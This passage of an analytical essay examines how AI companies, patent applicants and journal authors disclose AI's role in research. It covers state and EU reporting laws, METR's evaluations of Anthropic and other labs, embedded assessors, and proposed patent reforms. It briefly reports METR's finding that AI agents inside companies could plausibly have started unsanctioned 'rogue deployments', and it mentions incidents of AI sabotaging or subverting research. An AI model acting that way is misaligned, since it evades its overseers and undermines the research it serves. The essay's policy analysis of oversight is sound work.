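They also limited the ban on false or misleading statements by exempting any that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. The ban is still stricter than the test for inequitable conduct in patent law, which even a grossly careless applicant can escape. But it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages that risk. A company probably wouldn't break it by announcing that AI wrote 40 percent of its code when the real figure was 80 percent.

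New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power. These developers will send their summaries on internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Davis Polk, while California normally allows 15 days.

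The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models, describing how the company uses the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This is the closest any of the three comes to requiring information about AI research automation. But the report is due when a company puts a model on the market, so a company might never have to report on a model it only uses internally.

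| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Past and expected uses of the model, including for developing other models |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Department of Financial Services, in confidence | EU AI Office |
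| Frequency | Every three months, or on another written schedule | Every three months | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models |
| False statements | Illegal if material, unless in good faith and reasonable | The attorney general can sue | The European Commission can fine companies that give it misleading information on request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
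| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors | No section of its own; the state's general labor law applies | An EU directive protects employees and contractors |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Only the EU's fine is large enough by itself to affect such a company's decisions.

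The two state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the dispute over whether federal law should replace state rules on AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but his administration has also promoted a single federal law, which Congress could pass to override the state laws.

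### A truthful report can leave out AI's share

Suppose AI leads 10 percent of a company's research tasks in the spring and 60 percent in the autumn. If the company's risk assessments both conclude that a catastrophe is unlikely, its two summaries for California could be honest and almost identical, and the state would not learn of the increase.

Chan and colleagues observe that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They have in mind standard indicators such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. They also want to know how companies divide research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research work. Economists need that breakdown to estimate whether faster research would keep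 accelerating further research or run into diminishing returns.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) turns the general duties into questions that a company could answer. It proposes that companies report at least every 90 days, and sooner if they significantly change how they use their models. Each report would cover what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards exist and who is in charge. One question is whether the models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days.

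Another question is what proportion of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and how. The proportion may be one of the more useful figures. If engineers can carefully read 300 changes a week and AI raises the number of changes from 300 to 3,000, the reviewed share falls from 100 to 10 percent. A company could keep the figure high by having engineers glance at each change, so it also needs to be asked how they review them.

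Charnock and colleagues would let companies give the public a summary and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This confidentiality helps because a company that must publish whatever it finds may choose to investigate less thoroughly.

### Would a company mislead the regulator?

Charnock and colleagues think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead". SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks, which leaves a written record that regulators can use against them if their claims prove false or incomplete. But Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify a report, and that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check.

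A written record deters lying only if somebody later discovers the truth. A generic manufacturer did so when it found that the drug company Belcher had told two agencies different things about its drug. Competitors usually expose false patent claims, but they can't read an AI company's confidential summaries. Even if a company were certain to be caught, a false summary that saved it $20 million would be worth far more than the $1 million fine, unless the company also lost customers or staff.

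So far, flattering presentation is better documented than lying. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is more revealing, because METR read both the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup at less than double. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

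Anthropic's public statement was probably true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but many readers would have assumed the figure was well below 2. Anthropic's own early warning threshold is also roughly a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. A duty to publish the estimate and its range would address this kind of wording, which a ban on false statements does not.

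Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that checking companies' claims should come first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that most of these claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the evidence for themselves and tell a competent evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company.

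### A check on four companies at once

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

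METR sent each company a private report, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could publish. No company could veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw at any point before approving its information, and METR would not have disclosed it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left after seeing an unflattering draft. The companies could also have their information removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

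METR disclosed how depending on the companies' goodwill affected its reporting. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to hold criticism to a higher standard than praise.

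### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied one company in more depth in its assessment of research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from August 12 to October 29 the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

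Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a company version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

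METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current speedup, and its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, AI would be responsible for 8 of the extra 10 points. Without AI, the company would have gained 12 points, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Whether AI has "doubled" the pace may therefore depend on whether the other causes of the speedup count.

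Staff impressions were much less useful. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

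Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had to leave out, among other things, estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, so its published figure of about 6 percent for safety is still self-reported.

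Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The company's worry about helping rivals is plausible, since rivals could use a description of what makes research faster to speed up their own. But that worry doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a government office that can keep it secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

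### Who chooses, who pays and who can redact?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since promised longer-term access for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who can see a company's systems, staff or records much as an employee can. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and a place to work.

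Anthropic's terms for reviewers have become less restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let the company veto it, but Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the review. In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

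| Check | What the outsiders could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it |
| METR's report on four companies | Internal models and private information | Redact its own information, or leave silently |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research | Internal data and interviews, but not the unreleased models | Redact any nonpublic information |
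| Anthropic's embedded METR team | Internal systems, with access like an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

In every case, the company chose the evaluator or agreed to take part. This is closer to the system that failed in Gujarat, where factories picked their own auditors, than to the random assignment that replaced it. Public reports make this less of a problem for AI companies than it was in Gujarat. The factories wanted a certificate, but an AI company gains little credibility from an evaluator that outside experts consider lenient.

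METR took no payment from Anthropic for its research assessment, though it used the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Lost access is harder to replace than a lost paying client, because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

There are also personal ties between assessors and AI companies. One member of the assessment team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would soon join METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues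 that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, with no shares in the company. Expertise and independence conflict somewhat, since most people who understand how a leading AI company trains its models have worked at one or know people who work there. Disclosing ties and having someone else review the work, as METR did, is probably the best answer for now.

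### Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

The comparison is weak on who chooses and pays the examiners. US banks can't select or dismiss their federal examiners. Many banks pay for their own supervision, but through compulsory fees to the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly charges American nuclear plants fees and stations its own resident inspectors at them. It moves the inspectors to other sites after several years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

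METR's terms let the public see more than bank examination does. A bank can't redact what an examiner tells the agency, but the public generally never sees the examiner's report. METR can at least publish its main conclusion and disclose where redactions affected it. Nuclear inspections come closest to combining unredacted reporting with publication, because the commission publishes most of the inspectors' findings.

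Examiners may not use the legal authority they have. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. This problem could be harder to avoid with AI companies, since a model can change greatly between two quarterly summaries.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require evaluations by accredited private auditors or public bodies, and fund the expertise needed to carry them out. So far, the arrangements with METR and the other assessors are based on agreements rather than legal requirements. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give anyone a right of access to the company.

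### What can staff tell an outsider?

An embedded assessor learns a lot from talking to staff. METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the company's internal measurements meant, and the researchers' disagreements about what caused the speedup were also evidence. But staff who fear for their jobs may answer only the exact question they are asked.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

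The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't establish which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company needs rules to protect valuable secrets, and researchers whose work includes briefing an evaluator could sincerely misjudge what those rules allow. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Employees who see three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute involving METR have a reason to tell METR less, unless the company spells out in advance what staff may share. The need for clear rules became more pressing the following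 month, when OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

SB 53's whistleblower rules offer little help. They protect only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report a substantial danger to public safety or a violation of the act. The rules cover reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who can investigate or fix the problem. They do not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, even when it works in the company's offices.

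## Should the penalty for admitting AI's role be removed?

Whistleblowers and outside evaluators can expose false statements about AI's role, but they don't reduce what people lose by telling the truth. Lawyers and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce that loss. Most of the proposals concern patents, where it is largest.

### Filing without an inventor

The two patent lawyers who warned of a "structural trap" want Congress to let the owners of inventions apply for patents without naming any inventor. Their draft changes the legal definition of an inventor from an "individual" to an "inventive entity", which would include AI systems. It repeals section 115, so nobody would have to sign an inventor's oath. It also lets any "legal or equitable owner" apply, even one who did not get the invention from a human. (An equitable owner is someone whom a court would treat as the owner even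 if another person holds the formal title.)

Under these rules, a chemist whose model designed an entire molecule could get a patent without lying. So could a company that, like Fortress Iron, can't find one of its inventors. Abbott (2023), the law professor who represented Thaler in the DABUS case, told a US Senate subcommittee that Israel and Austria already don't require applications to list an inventor.

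The patent office would learn nothing about AI's role, though, because the draft removes the question of who had the idea along with the penalty. If a patent's validity no longer depended on the answer, AI's role would rarely be material, so the duty of candor would rarely require applicants to disclose it either. When the lawyers say their plan preserves disclosure, they mean disclosure of the invention itself.

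The change could also hurt human inventors. Inline Plastics lost five patents because it deliberately left two human consultants off them. If applicants didn't have to name anybody, a company could leave out a consultant without making a false statement. Congress could limit the new rule to inventions that no human conceived, but then applicants would again have to say which inventions those were.

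The lawyers also considered a smaller change, which would stop courts from striking down a claim because an AI had conceived some or all of it. They rejected this because it might tempt people who had invented nothing to exaggerate their contributions. That seems right, since applicants would still have to name a human inventor but would risk much less by naming the wrong one.

### Naming the AI

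Abbott would still ask whether a human qualified as the inventor, but would not deny a patent if none did. The application would instead list the AI system, and the system's owner would own the patent. If a person and an AI had the idea together, the application would list both. In written answers to the senators, Abbott argued that listing AI systems would show the public how people and machines had made an invention, and would prevent people from taking undeserved credit.

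This proposal comes closest of the patent proposals to getting honest disclosure without penalizing it. Under it, Thaler's applications would not have failed for lack of a human inventor. Congress would have to change the statute, and opponents might argue that the Constitution lets Congress grant rights only to human "inventors", a question the courts have not settled.

Some of the penalty would remain. A chemist who rented the model from a software firm might give that firm a claim to the molecule by naming the model. Abbott expects owners, programmers and users to settle ownership by contract, and a drug company with good lawyers would do so. But someone who clicked through a chatbot's standard terms might feel safer naming only themselves. Employees could also lose money. In Germany, for example, they have a legal right to extra pay for inventions their employer claims, and crediting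 the model could reduce that pay.

Admitting AI's role could also hurt an applicant under the rule that a patent can't cover something obvious to an ordinary researcher in the field. Abbott suggests that where ordinary researchers routinely use AI, the test for obviousness should take this into account, perhaps by checking whether a commonly used system could easily reproduce the invention. This is sensible, but an applicant who reported that a standard model had produced the invention from one prompt would give the examiner strong evidence of obviousness. To avoid creating a new reason to hide AI's role, the patent office would have to apply the test to every application in the field, whether or not the applicant admitted using AI.

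Sun, in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, objects that inventors have legal responsibilities that AI systems can't yet fulfill. For instance, an AI can't answer for a false statement. That is a good reason to make a human sign the application, but the human could still truthfully state that the AI had the idea.

Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted similar wording. The inventor's entry named Thaler as the person "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention", according to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*. Thaler complained that nobody had asked him whether this was correct and that DABUS doesn't work from prompts. Even so, readers learn much more from the entry than they would from his name alone. An American applicant who wrote the same thing today would put the patent at risk.

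### A shorter right for AI-generated inventions

*Artificial intelligence is breaking patent law* (George and Walsh, 2022) proposes a separate right called AI-IP, backed by an international treaty. The right could last less than a patent's usual 20 years if AI makes inventing faster and easier. Lawmakers could also divide the rewards among the AI's developer, the person directing it and the owner of its training data. *Artificial Creations* (Shekhar, 2020) proposes a "diminished patent" that lasts just long enough for the owner to recover the investment. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the UK's patent office had consulted on a new right for "AI-devised inventions", but the government decided in 2022 to leave patent law unchanged.

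A short right would be better for a chemist who now risks getting nothing by disclosing AI's role. But anyone who claimed to have had the idea themselves could still get a full patent. For drugs, the difference in value could be large, because the term runs from the filing date and sales begin only after years of trials.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach the market, every protected year of sales is worth the same, and a full patent is worth 100. The table uses the hide-or-tell model and leaves out extensions and regulatory exclusivity.

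| Length of the AI right | Protected years of sales | Value of telling the truth | Detection needed with no sanction | Detection needed with a sanction of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years | 8 | 80 | 20% | about 13% |
| 15 years | 5 | 50 | 50% | about 33% |
| 12 years | 2 | 20 | 80% | about 53% |

Cutting the patent term from 20 years to 15 halves the reward for a chemist who admits AI's role. Even with a sanction of 50, the patent office would have to catch a third of those who hid AI's role to make disclosure the better choice, and it currently has no good way to catch them.

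Shekhar sees this problem in copyright, where smaller rewards might lead people to hide AI's role, and suggests compulsory disclosure with fines. Shekhar also points out that some businesses advertise AI's part in a work because it helps them sell the work at very high prices. That may be true of art, but patients are unlikely to pay more for a drug because AI designed it.

Tying the term to the investment might narrow the gap for drugs, because clinical trials are so expensive that a drug might get a nearly full term. It would also give companies a reason to inflate their costs.

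Abbott calls a separate right a double standard, because companies might choose between people and AI depending on which brought more legal protection. They might also avoid the choice by using AI and crediting people. A declaration would also force applicants with mixed projects to choose one label. A chemist who designed half of a molecule would have a strong reason to call it AI-assisted, and could often do so in good faith.

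### Treating AI as a tool

US patent policy now treats AI as a tool and doesn't require applicants to disclose its use. In 2023, Google's head of patent policy told senators that the industry's uses of AI were "well within the zone where humans are properly named as inventors" (Bloomberg Law, *Google Asks US for Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Patents*, 2023). That claim is harder to defend now that models propose entire molecules.

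The penalty for admitting AI's role remains even if the patent office doesn't ask about AI, because the named human must still have conceived the invention. PC Mag's *US Patent Office* (2025) quotes Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, who suspects that "applicants will lie about who made AI-generated inventions" and that the office will let them. He expects the owners to have trouble enforcing those patents in court.

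Congress could go further and count whoever used the AI as the inventor, even if that person contributed nothing inventive. Abbott considers this worse than naming the AI but better than no patent. Users would no longer have to lie about being the inventor, since even a chemist who typed a one-sentence prompt could truthfully sign as the legal inventor.

It would also make the patent record useless for finding out what AI does. In ten years, nobody could tell from it whether AI had designed 1% of new drugs or 90%. The patent office could recover some of this information by confidentially surveying a random sample of inventors, because their answers would no longer put their patents at risk.

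### Rewarding fuller disclosure

In *Artificial Intelligence Inventions & Patent Disclosure*, Ebrahim (2020) instead proposes a range of incentives to reward applicants who disclose more, along with deposits of data. Ebrahim worries that AI can produce inventions that look as if a person had made and tested them when nobody has, and that examiners can't tell the difference. Even if applicants admit using AI, other researchers may be unable to repeat the work because they can't see how the system operates.

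When inventors can't adequately describe a new microorganism in words, patent law already lets them deposit a sample that others can obtain. A chemist might likewise deposit the data behind a model that designs molecules.

The incentives would have to be large to persuade the people with the most to hide. Suppose the patent office offered faster examination and a $5,000 discount. A chemist who had substantially redesigned the AI's molecule might accept, because explaining the AI's role would carry little risk. A company with a drug patent worth hundreds of millions of dollars wouldn't risk it for a discount. Incentives would therefore work much better if Congress first removed the threat that disclosure poses to the patent. They could also encourage exaggeration, since an applicant might run a finished molecule through a chatbot just to qualify.

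Data deposits might deter companies that regard their training data as their most valuable secret. Ebrahim leaves the question of when inventors would choose secrecy over a patent to future research. A deposit also shows what a model could have done, not what the chemist did. An examiner rerunning the model would need the original prompts and might still get a different molecule.

### The case for keeping the penalty

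Patents give inventors a temporary monopoly to reward the effort and expense of inventing. If a model can produce a molecule for a few dollars, a 20-year monopoly may make the drug more expensive without encouraging extra effort. Shekhar argues that rewarding machine output as generously as human work would undermine human creativity. George and Walsh mention the fear that AI systems could overwhelm patent offices with applications. Sun adds that overly broad patent protection reduces the knowledge that everyone can use.

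*AI-Generated Inventions* (2024), in the *Southern California Law Review*, separates the cost of inventing something from the cost of bringing it to market. A molecule that costs nothing to design still needs expensive trials, and a company may not pay for them if its rivals can sell the same drug. The article cites inventions made with US government money before 1980. Companies had licensed fewer than 5 percent of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25–30 percent of the patents for which the government let companies keep title. The comparison probably overstates the effect, since companies had more reason to keep title to inventions they already expected to sell.

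If trials are the main expense, Congress could reward them directly by lengthening regulatory exclusivity for new drugs. That protection doesn't require an inventor's declaration, so the chemist could tell the truth about AI's role without losing it. Longer exclusivity wouldn't help the inventor of a new battery or bottle cap, because the FDA doesn't approve those.

Fear of a flood of applications is a weaker reason to keep the penalty, because the penalty stops only applicants who admit what AI did. A company that listed its chemists as the inventors of 10,000 molecules designed by AI would avoid it. Higher fees, a stricter test for obviousness or an annual limit on applications like NIH's would slow honest and dishonest applicants alike.

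### Hiding AI statements from reviewers

Journals and conferences could lower their own penalty for disclosing AI use without waiting for a new law. Authors would report their AI use when they submitted a paper, but reviewers and editors would not see the statement until after the decision. The journal or conference would then publish the statement with the paper. Many conferences already hide authors' names from reviewers, so this would be fairly easy to set up.

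Authors who had relied heavily on AI would benefit most, since only they lost ratings in the experiment with AI reviewers. With the statement hidden, they would not endanger the paper's acceptance by admitting that an agent had run the experiments. They would still have to face readers and hiring committees later, so some would keep understating AI's role.

But reviewers may need to know how AI was used in order to judge a paper. If an agent ran 200 experiments and the paper reports the best five, a reviewer who knew this might ask for the other 195. A journal could reduce the problem by showing reviewers the disclosure statement after they had submitted their ratings and letting them change a rating only if they identified a specific flaw. This would still allow some prejudice, but editors could see how much by comparing the two ratings. A conference could also show the statements to a random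 half of its human reviewers from the start, which would measure the penalty directly.

Rejected papers need a rule too. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, so if their AI disclosures also became public, reviewers at the authors' next conference could see them. Publishing only totals for rejected papers would protect the authors while still showing how common each use of AI was.

Hiding the statement from reviewers can't help when the AI use itself breaks the rules, as it can at NIH.

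### Confidential reports from AI companies

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting on how far AI companies have automated their research, perhaps combining the figures into industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverted research, how companies divide their computing power, and computing's share of research spending. They rate the information on high-stakes decisions and the division of computing power as highly sensitive, so companies are unlikely to publish it voluntarily.

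Confidentiality would also reduce the motive to exaggerate, since a company can't attract customers with a number that only a government office sees. The office could compare that number with the company's public claims, much as METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

It wouldn't remove companies' fear of regulation, however, because the government would read the reports. Chan and colleagues warn that this fear might lead companies to understate automation, and suggest that outside organizations could collect the data using standard methods.

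A safe harbor could help with past mistakes. A company that corrected an old figure or reported an incident late could avoid a fine, and the law could prevent shareholders from using the report in a lawsuit. But the safe harbor shouldn't stop the government from acting on what it learns. If a company reports that its AI systems are sabotaging experiments, officials may have to demand better monitoring, however honest the report was, so disclosure will still have some downside for the company.

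The best argument against confidential reports is that they can protect companies that behave badly. Suppose four companies report 5, 5, 10 and 180 incidents of AI subverting research. If the government publishes only the total of 200, nobody outside can tell that one company had 90% of them. Customers and job applicants can't hold the incidents against that company, and the public won't know if the office that received the reports does nothing. Outside critics such as Kwa and Redwood Research also can't examine the reports.

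Industry totals don't always protect secrets. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

Governments could set different disclosure rules for different figures. There is a good case for keeping computing budgets confidential for a year or two, because they reveal a company's strategy. Incident counts reveal more about a company's conduct, so the public has a stronger claim to see each named company's count, along with test results showing how well it detects such incidents.
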